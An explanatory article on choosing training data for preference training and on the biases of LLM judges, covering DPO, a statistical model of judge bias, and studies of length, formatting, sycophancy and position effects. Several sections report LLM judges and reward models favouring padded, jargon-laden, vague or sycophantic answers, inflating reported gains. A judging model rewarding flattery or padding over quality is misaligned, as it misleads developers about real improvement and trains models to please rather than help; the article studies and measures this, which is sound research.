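# Data selection for preference training and the biases of LLM judges

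## How training data is selected and how the result is judged

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one word fragment at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, from which it learns language and general knowledge, and then on a far smaller set of examples that turn it into an assistant. Data selection, or curation, means choosing the examples for that second stage from a larger pool.

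A request such as "write a travel blog post" has no single correct answer to check against. Since 2023, developers have therefore often measured the result of training with an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to score answers or pick the better of two. Judges also help to build the training data. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on making such judges less biased, treats model evaluation and preference training as two uses of one technique. Using judges for both can inflate the reported gains. If a judge scores long answers higher whether or not the length helps, the data it selects will contain longer answers, and a model trained on that data will write longer ones. A judge with the same bias will then record an improvement, of which part is real and part comes from the bias.

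### From example answers to preference pairs

The second stage usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers to instructions. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, training raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the model $\pi$ assigns to that answer. SFT trains the model to reproduce mediocre examples as well as excellent ones, so developers control quality at this step mainly by choosing the examples.

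Preference training works from comparisons instead. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgments of this kind are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. To learn from them, a developer needs some link between a hidden measure of quality and an observed choice. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$, its reward, and derives the probability of a choice from the difference between two rewards:

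$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Adding ten points to both answers changes nothing, since only the difference counts. (The same model can rank chatbots from users' votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code for a public leaderboard, fits it to votes and also has a version that adjusts for style.)

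A reward model is a network that learns $r$ from preference pairs. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers then train the language model to maximise the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for diverging from a reference model, usually the SFT model.

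Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best solution to the penalised problem is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward, however, gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the probabilities of two answers under two models:

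$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{k(y_w)}{k(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $k(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer $y$ under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average is taken over all preference pairs.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents the derivation in this form. At the first training step, the model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal one and every pair contributes $\log 2$ to the loss. Each update then favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

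This loss uses labels that mark which answer was preferred, and it has no term for quality. Training therefore reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If the chosen answers are both better and longer, the loss does not separate quality from length.

### How judgments become scores

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, maths and coding. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, marks every answer out of 10, and a model's score is its mean mark over the 160 answers.

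AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge sees each pair of answers, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which it prefers the new model's answer. The first version used text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, as the baseline. *RainbowPO* (2024), a study of DPO variants, reports that AlpacaEval was validated against 20,000 human annotations. The second version adds the length-controlled win rate from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

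Arena-Hard also compares answers with a baseline's, using 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. On that website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A language model selected the prompts for difficulty, so the benchmark relies on model judgments both to choose prompts and to score answers.

A judge's scores and pairwise comparisons do not always agree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet prefer the second when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A ranking on MT-Bench therefore may not carry over to AlpacaEval, even with the same judge.

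The case for trusting these scores rests largely on their agreement with human judgments. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human experts picked the same winner in 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, compared with 81% for two humans. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where chance would give 33%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better. Research on data curation typically compares two versions of the same model that differ only in their training data, so agreement on those pairs is likely to be near the low end of this range.

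### One dataset from prompts to leaderboard

Developers still use UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an LLM judge scored the answers. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they randomly drew four models from a pool of 17, from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and collected one answer from each. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

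In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) made preference pairs from the UltraFeedback marks, using the answer with the highest mean mark as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. They had already fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on the pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, and had GPT-4 judge the result. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and won 90.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and which Meta had trained on human feedback, scored 6.86 and won 92.7%.

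Developers can use an LLM judge in such a pipeline to select which examples to keep, to label one answer of a pair as chosen, and to evaluate the trained model. Zephyr's developers used GPT-4 for all three. They used the same scores for selection and labelling, keeping the highest-scoring answer in the dataset and labelling it as chosen. Tunstall and colleagues named the evaluation as their main limitation, because GPT-4 was known to favour models distilled from it and verbose answers that might be wrong.

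Tunstall and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that varies the training steps one at a time, shows that training on answers GPT-4 prefers does not always raise a model's scores when GPT-4 is the judge. After SFT on the dialogues alone, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and 85.7% on AlpacaEval. A further round of SFT on the answers that GPT-4 had ranked highest lowered the scores to 6.19 and 78.5%. Replacing that further round with one round of DPO gave 7.00 and 86.1%. Tunstall and colleagues call this a large increase on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval change is 0.4 points, which is smaller than the stated error of about 1.2. Their results on tests with known answers do not show what the preference data added either, because they compare Zephyr with other developers' models and not with the same model before DPO.

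*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic design. It takes the UltraFeedback prompts, generates answers with 30 open models, and has a large language model score them on the same four qualities. Several of the selection rules it compares also use a judge, as does AlpacaEval 2, one of its final tests. It also uses three benchmarks that don't require a judge's opinion of an essay: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instructions that a program can check were followed) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

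### A model of the judge's taste

A small statistical model makes the worry precise. Let a judge's score for an answer be

$$J = Q + bL + e$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the answer, $L$ is a feature that does not make it better, such as surplus length, and $e$ is noise. All three are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient $b$ is the strength of the taste. At $b = 0.5$, one standard deviation of extra length earns an answer as much as half a standard deviation of quality.

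Curation changes the average $Q$ and $L$ of the trained model's answers by $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta L$. If the judge that evaluates these answers gives $L$ a weight of $b'$, the reported gain is $\Delta Q + b'\Delta L$. The hypothesis is that $b'\Delta L$ is positive and large enough to matter in published results.

Suppose developers keep the 10% of examples with the highest $J$. Keeping the top tenth of a normal distribution raises its mean by 1.755 standard deviations, a figure known as the selection intensity. The variance of $J$ is $1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25$, so its standard deviation is 1.5. Each component rises by the intensity times its covariance with $J$, divided by 1.5:

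$$\Delta Q = 1.755 \times \frac{1}{1.5} = 1.17, \qquad \Delta L = 1.755 \times \frac{0.5}{1.5} = 0.59$$

If the trained model takes over both shifts in full, a judge with the same preferences reports a gain of $1.17 + 0.5 \times 0.585 = 1.46$, of which 0.29, or a fifth, is bias. If the selection step instead uses a rule that keeps the longest tenth based on length alone, quality does not change and $L$ rises by 1.755, but the evaluating judge still reports a gain of 0.88.

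When selection and evaluation use different judges, the biased share of the reported gain is $bb'/(1 + bb')$. Because this share depends on the product of the two judges' biases, a bias that either judge lacks contributes nothing on average, while the share from a common bias rises quickly as it strengthens in both. The share is about 4% when $b = b' = 0.2$ and half when $b = b' = 1$.

Full transfer from data to model is a generous assumption, and quality may well transfer less easily than style. If the model picked up all of the shift in length but only half of the shift in quality, the judge's figure would be 0.88, and a third of that would be bias. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence of this when they fine-tuned Llama 7B on 3,000 conversations, picked for variety from multi-turn exchanges with GPT-4, and separately on a full collection with about 77 times as much text. The two models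 scored nearly the same on MT-Bench, at 5.95 and 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the base model scored 35.2%, the model trained on the small selection 37.3%, and the model trained on the full collection 47.1%. They concluded that a small, good dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers without adding much knowledge.

Independence is the other doubtful assumption. A longer answer may be longer because it covers more of the question, or because it is padded. If $Q$ and $L$ have correlation $\rho$, the variance of $J$ becomes $2 + b^2 + 2b\rho$, and the shifts in $Q$ and $L$ are proportional to $1 + b\rho$ and $b + \rho$. For $b = 0.5$ and the top 10% the results are:

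| Rule for keeping 10% | Correlation of Q and L | Change in Q | Change in L | Gain the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest judge score | 0 | 1.17 | 0.59 | 1.46 |
| Longest | 0 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Highest judge score | +0.3 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 1.70 |
| Longest | +0.3 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Highest judge score | −0.3 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| Longest | −0.3 | −0.53 | 1.76 | 0.35 |

If length and quality are positively correlated, selecting for length also selects for some quality, and a long answer is no longer evidence of a biased process. If the correlation is negative, the judge's scores can rise while quality falls, as in the last row. Developers have some influence over the correlation. For example, Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same families in their pool so that the same writing style would appear at several levels of quality.

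### Five tests of a reported gain

Each term of the model suggests a way to test a published gain. Length control addresses $\Delta L$ by estimating what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. In the independent case, it reduces the reported gain of 1.46 to the true 1.17. It corrects for a taste for headings or flattery only to the extent that these go with length, so a gain that survives length control may still reflect other biases. Where length and quality rise together, the correction also removes some of the quality. At a correlation of 0.3, a regression that removes everything length can predict would put the gain at 1.00 when the true figure is 1.26, so a gain that shrinks under length control may still have been partly real.

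Using an unrelated judge changes $b'$. Cui and colleagues did this on 266 comparisons with Claude 3 Sonnet, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Their models' average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4, 76.1% according to Claude, and 64.3% by majority vote of three human annotators. Claude therefore agreed with GPT-4 on the direction of the result, but its figure was about twelve points above the human one. If a gain disappears under a competent new judge, there is reason to suspect that it came from the first judge's peculiarities. A gain that persists may mean that both judges are right or that they share the same taste, and this comparison alone can't distinguish the two.

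Checkable benchmarks score a model against known answers or by running a program. This removes the judge's opinion and sets $b'$ to zero, but it also changes what counts as quality. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward model built on UltraFeedback and other preference data. Its average win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, while its average on question-answering benchmarks rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. The model may have gained much more in taste than in ability, but the benchmarks could also have missed some improvements, because exact-match questions do not measure tone, completeness or tact. Zheng and colleagues observe that such benchmarks often fail to separate chat models from the base models that users like far less. Checkable benchmarks are good at exposing lost knowledge or accuracy, but they are close to useless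 for judging whether writing such as travel blog posts has improved.

A selection rule's contribution, or curation gain, is the difference in performance between training on the data it selects and training on a random subset of the same size from the same pool. Melikidze and colleagues rebuilt UltraFeedback's rule, under which a judge scores four answers and the best is paired with a random one of the other three. Training on these pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.2 percentage points over the starting model. Training on randomly drawn pairs raised it by 7.7 points, and the 0.5-point difference is smaller than the 0.8 points they treat as meaningful. A judge still chose the better answer in each random pair, so the comparison tests how pairs are selected but not how they are labelled.

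The longest-answer baseline is a stricter test because it ignores content. In the model with $Q$ and $L$ independent, it produces 60% of the judged gain of full selection without improving quality. When an elaborate method only ties with this baseline, the evaluation does not show that the method does more than find long answers. Long answers in that pool may really be better, in which case the simple rule is a good one and the elaborate method is unnecessary.

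Human evaluation comes closest to measuring $Q$, if quality means what people value in an answer. It is slow and expensive, and the samples are small. A win rate of 64% on 266 comparisons has a standard error of about three points, as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the human majority in Cui and colleagues' check. Their annotators, who were students, agreed with one another on only 55 to 58% of comparisons, ties included. They also disagreed widely with GPT-4 on some sets of prompts, but these differences offset each other in the averages. On one set the humans gave the new models 46% of wins and GPT-4 gave them 61%, while on another the humans gave them 68% and GPT-4 gave them 57%. People can also have a $b$ of their own, and an annotator in a hurry may not check facts. For the reasoning questions, Cui and colleagues asked an expert to work out the correct answers, and the resulting wins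 and losses were close to the annotators' votes.

Readers can easily overlook whether a result involved any human votes. Critics of Chatbot Arena claimed that a developer could gain 112% there by training on data from the site. Chatbot Arena replied that the experiment behind this figure used Arena-Hard, which relies on an LLM judge and no human labels, so it was not evidence about Chatbot Arena's own leaderboard. The site had an obvious interest in the dispute, but its distinction between an LLM judge's verdicts and human votes is sound.

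## What LLM judges reward when quality is held fixed

How much of a reported gain could be bias depends on $b$, the weight a judge gives to a feature that does not make an answer better. This weight is hard to estimate from ordinary pairs of answers, because the longer or more neatly formatted answer is often also the better one. An experimenter needs two answers that differ in one feature and as little else as possible, plus some evidence of what people think of the difference.

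### Rewriting an answer twice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. When a language model makes a pair by lengthening an answer, it also smooths the wording and leaves other traces of its own style, and a judge comparing the two versions may react to those changes.

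The RATE protocol (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) rewrites each answer twice. GPT-4o answers a question, then rewrites the answer to strengthen one feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrites that version to weaken the feature again. The judge compares the two rewritten versions and never sees the original. Because both versions are rewrites, any other changes that GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting should largely cancel.

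The edits don't perfectly isolate one feature from quality. In the published example of lengthening, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words. The instruction for vagueness asks for breadth without detail, which makes an answer worse for most purposes. The design therefore needs human judgments to show whether readers cared about the change.

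Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. These were paid online workers for four features and three of the authors for vagueness. Seven models judged the same pairs. Four were reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, whose developers had all used the Skywork collection of preference pairs. The other three were LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

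Let $m_i$ be 1 if a model prefers the version of pair $i$ with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is the rate at which the model picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is the rate at which it disagrees with people. A model can match people's skew and still have high miscalibration if, for example, it picks the flattering answer as often as they do but in different pairs. Choosing at random gives an expected miscalibration of 50%, whatever people prefer.

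### What the models chose and what people chose

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vague version in about 61%. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. Further training on pairs in which the biased answer loses reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%.

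Lists were different because people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models, which chose it in 89.5% of pairs. Miscalibration was only about 15%. Since people shared this preference, it is hard to call it a bias.

The LLM judges' choices conflicted with people's most on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models picked sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did.

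The human majority is a weaker standard for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the lowest possible value is 67%. Length scored 71.9% and sycophancy 74.1%, so all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random would all agree on 25%. The majority vote on any one of these pairs is therefore little better than noise, which must account for some of the measured miscalibration. The skews are more trustworthy because they average over the pairs. Even so, a human rate of 50% for sycophancy could mean that readers were indifferent to mild flattery, or that it pleased some and annoyed others.

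Under the model $J = Q + bL + e$, if two answers are equally good and differ in $L$ by $d$ standard deviations, the judge picks the one with more of the feature with probability $\Phi(bd/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 60% therefore corresponds to $bd = 0.36$ and a rate of 80% to $bd = 1.19$. Nobody measured $d$ for these rewrites. If they moved a feature by two standard deviations, $b$ would be about 0.2 for the reward models' bias toward length and 0.6 for the LLM judges' bias toward sycophancy, so the earlier illustrative value of 0.5 would be within a realistic range. The figure for length is probably too low, because people thought the longer versions were worse.

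### Where the reward models could have learned it

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the resulting preference. On average across the five features, people slightly preferred answers with less of the feature (mean correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favoured answers with more of it (+0.36).

They then examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn preferences from such imbalances, and the preference for jargon can mislead it. In ordinary data, technical vocabulary often comes with expertise, so slightly preferring it is reasonable. But when the rewrites separated the vocabulary from the content, people chose the answer with jargon in only about a fifth of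 pairs, while the reward models still chose it in almost half.

This explanation works less well for length and vagueness. Both features had about the same relation to the labels in the training sample as in the controlled pairs, where people on balance disliked them. The reward models' bias toward these features must also have another source, perhaps the underlying language models.

### When the worse answer has the attractive feature

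In practice two answers are seldom equally good, and a bias changes the verdict only when it outweighs the real difference. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested this with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs with a known human preference. For features of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. They then counted the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. Results for eight of their 18 judges, in per cent, were:

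| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Sycophancy | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
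| Skywork reward model v0.2 (8B) | 22.2 | 46.8 | 13.6 | – | 20.6 |
| Skywork reward model V2 (Llama, 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 | – | 11.4 |

(The reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect them.)

Judges have become much more robust since GPT-3.5 Turbo, and so have reward models between two Skywork generations. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to this robustness. A Llama-based reward model from another developer matched the newer Skywork model's accuracy of 83% but lost about twice as many correct verdicts (23.3% against 11.4%).

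Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the three judges that usually chose the flattering answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, but here sycophancy overturned only 8.1% of its correct verdicts. The two results are compatible under the statistical model, in which a judge that picks the flattering answer 80% of the time at equal quality picks it 28% of the time when the plain answer is two standard deviations better, and 10% when it is three better. Data curation compares answers that are close in quality, so the equal-quality figure is more relevant there.

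The flip rates can overstate bias, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random will lose some correct ones even if it has no bias. Over 4,504 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about two points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of more than 21 points. For the best judges, much of the flip rate may therefore be noise. The flip rates can also understate bias, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the edited pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human preference. For length, this left 291 of 500 pairs. Gemini may have disagreed on some of the discarded pairs because of the added length, and in that case the benchmark underestimates any biases that strong judges share.

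### Formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, isolated formatting more directly by presenting the same content in two versions, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullets and bold type. Five judges compared the two versions of 50 answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, from −1 to +1. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Every judge except Llama had a stronger bias toward markdown than toward longer answers or a particular position.

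The preference for markdown varied with the subject. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Headings and lists may make a technical answer better, so Soumik and one other person also chose between versions of 30 of the answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o picked it 73 to 97% of the time.

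This does not fit well with the results from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose readers preferred the structured version in about nine pairs out of ten. The texts differed, and two annotators with 30 pairs are too few to settle the matter. For now, whether a judge's preference for formatting counts as a large bias or as good sense depends on which human standard is used.

### Length, judge by judge

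To test length, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash pad answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. On the same −1 to +1 scale, where positive scores favour the longer version, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs the standard error is roughly 0.14, so the last two scores are indistinguishable from zero. They also depended on the prompt, rising to +0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.14 for Claude when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores, with each pair judged in both orders. All five judges did recognise missing content. They chose a full answer over the same answer cut to about 40% of its length in 88 to 100% of 25 pairs.

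Padded answers are artificial, and people like some length too. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, therefore used people as the yardstick. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of ordinary model answers in seven languages, with human preferences on five criteria such as relevance and naturalness. Twelve judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons on average, and people did so in 60.2%. The excess over people, in percentage points, differed by judge:

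| Judge | Excess preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.2 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 |

A judge that answered at random would pick the longer answer half the time and score about −10 on this measure, so the low figures at the bottom don't indicate good judgment. The three smallest judges also often failed to give a usable verdict. Among the rest, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B came closest to people. The excess for overall quality was zero when the two lengths were within 25% of each other and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. It also varied by language, averaging +7.5 points in English and −2.8 in Hindi, where the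 annotators themselves chose the longer answer 77% of the time. Only one annotator labelled each pair, with a later review, so there is no measure of how much annotators agreed.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied scientific question answering with cited sources. The researchers fitted a regression to 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a collection of votes by scientific researchers, holding constant the number and variety of citations and the amount of unique content in each answer. When an answer was one standard deviation longer relative to its rival, its win rate was higher by 10.1 points with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, 11.1 with Gemma 3 27B and 9.4 with Qwen3 30B. The effect was −1.2 points for the human voters, which is not distinguishable from zero, and zero for Skywork-Critic 70B, a model trained specifically to judge.

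Skywork-Critic had no length bias, but it penalised responses with many citations by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 for people. The four reward models trained on Skywork data show that training on preferences does not reliably remove length bias. Telling the judges to disregard length changed at most 3% of their verdicts.

People's preference for length also varies between collections. In a second, much smaller collection of 169 pairs, judged by doctoral-level annotators, a standard deviation of extra length raised human preference by 21.4 points but raised the preference of Llama, Gemma and Qwen by only 5.9 to 11.2 points. Relative to these annotators, the LLM judges gave length too little weight.

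Among the judges that appear in more than one of these studies, Llama 3.3 70B tended to favour longer answers in all three. The others were less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test but stayed close to human preferences in PRIMEAPE. Claude Sonnet 4 did not favour padded answers, but it chose the longer of two natural answers more often than people did. Developers therefore have to measure a judge's length bias on the kind of text it will evaluate.

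### Position

Some judges favour whichever answer comes first. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B picked the first answer in both orders in 45.7% of decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured neither position overall, although about 13% of their verdicts still changed when the answers were swapped. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five newer LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. They subtract the verdict changes that occur when a judge receives the same prompt again, which removes the noise that inflates JudgeBiasBench's flip rates. They also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities without writing text, and all eight changed verdicts when the answers were swapped.

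Position is the least worrying of these biases for data selection. An answer's position in the judge's prompt is not part of the answer, so a model trained on the selected data cannot learn it. Judging every pair in both orders also cancels the average effect.

### Longer answers that earn their scores

The regression on citations and the comparison with people in PRIMEAPE both use natural answers, in which length and content vary together. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how misleading a raw correlation can be in such cases. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using the official scoring standard where the examiners had published one.

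Lin concludes that an answer covering more of the required points is both longer and better, and that a wordy style doesn't raise the score in itself. Within a question, longer answers scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for each of the six judges, which on its own would suggest a strong length bias. But the two models' mean scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 of full marks for Luna and 0.868 for Sonnet, even though Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520. Luna's scores also rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while the length of its answers barely changed.

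The argument is sound as a warning about correlations, but the evidence that the judges are unbiased is weaker. There were only two writing styles, each used by one model. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges rewarded their length, the averages could also be equal, and this can't be ruled out without human markers.

The setting also matters, because the finding that style earns nothing comes from judges that usually had an official answer to check against. A judge comparing two travel blog posts on AlpacaEval has no such answer. When Lin removed the detailed criteria from 12 of the questions but kept any official answers, the grades hardly changed. When Lin removed the official answers as well, agreement between the judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that they are interchangeable, and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

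## AlpaGasus and the 1,000 longest answers

In 2023 a common way to make a cheap chat model was to fine-tune a small open model on answers from a stronger commercial one. Stanford University's Alpaca collection contained 52,002 such examples, with answers by text-davinci-003. Many of the answers were poor. One instruction asked for a company logo, and the answer was a placeholder meaning "no output". Another asked whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, and the answer began "Animal: No". Volunteers had been cleaning the collection by hand. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used a language model to clean it in *AlpaGasus*.

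### Filtering Alpaca by score

Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, rate the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, just under 18% of the total. They fine-tuned Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on this subset, using the same training script as for the full set. For the smaller model, training time fell from 80 minutes to 14.

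GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets, with each pair shown in both orders. At both model sizes, it preferred AlpaGasus to the model trained on all of Alpaca on every test set. It also preferred AlpaGasus to a model trained on 9,000 random examples, which is the fairer test of the selection rule. A looser threshold of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples, and the model trained on them beat the full-data model on only two of the four test sets.

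The evaluation prompt asked GPT-4 to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so the prompt itself favored detailed answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prompt that told the judge not to let length influence it, and AlpaGasus stayed ahead on all four sets. This does little to rule out length bias, because Hou and colleagues found that such an instruction changes very few verdicts.

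On four tests with known answers, covering reasoning, reading, programming and general knowledge, AlpaGasus beat the random subset every time, by an average of 1.1 points at 7B and 0.8 at 13B. Some of these leads are tiny, such as one extra problem solved out of 164 on HumanEval, the programming test. Against the full set, AlpaGasus was slightly ahead on three tests and behind on MMLU, by 2.1 points at 7B and 1.8 at 13B, which left it about 0.2 points behind on average across the four. Selection therefore seems to have produced a small real improvement over random choice, but its advantage over the full set appears mainly in GPT-4's verdicts.

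A human study supported those verdicts to some extent. Chen and colleagues drew 40 prompts from each test set and showed three participants the answers of two 13B models, AlpaGasus, trained on the selected data, and a model trained on all of Alpaca. The majority vote gave AlpaGasus 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 96 prompts that weren't ties would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The guidelines asked participants to consider relevance, completeness, coherence and accuracy, and did not mention length. The completeness criterion gave participants a reason to favour the longer answer, though whether that counts as bias depends on what the extra text contained. The study also didn't test the model trained on the random subset, so it is stronger evidence for AlpaGasus as a model than for ChatGPT's scores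 as a way to choose data.

### A rule that ignores content

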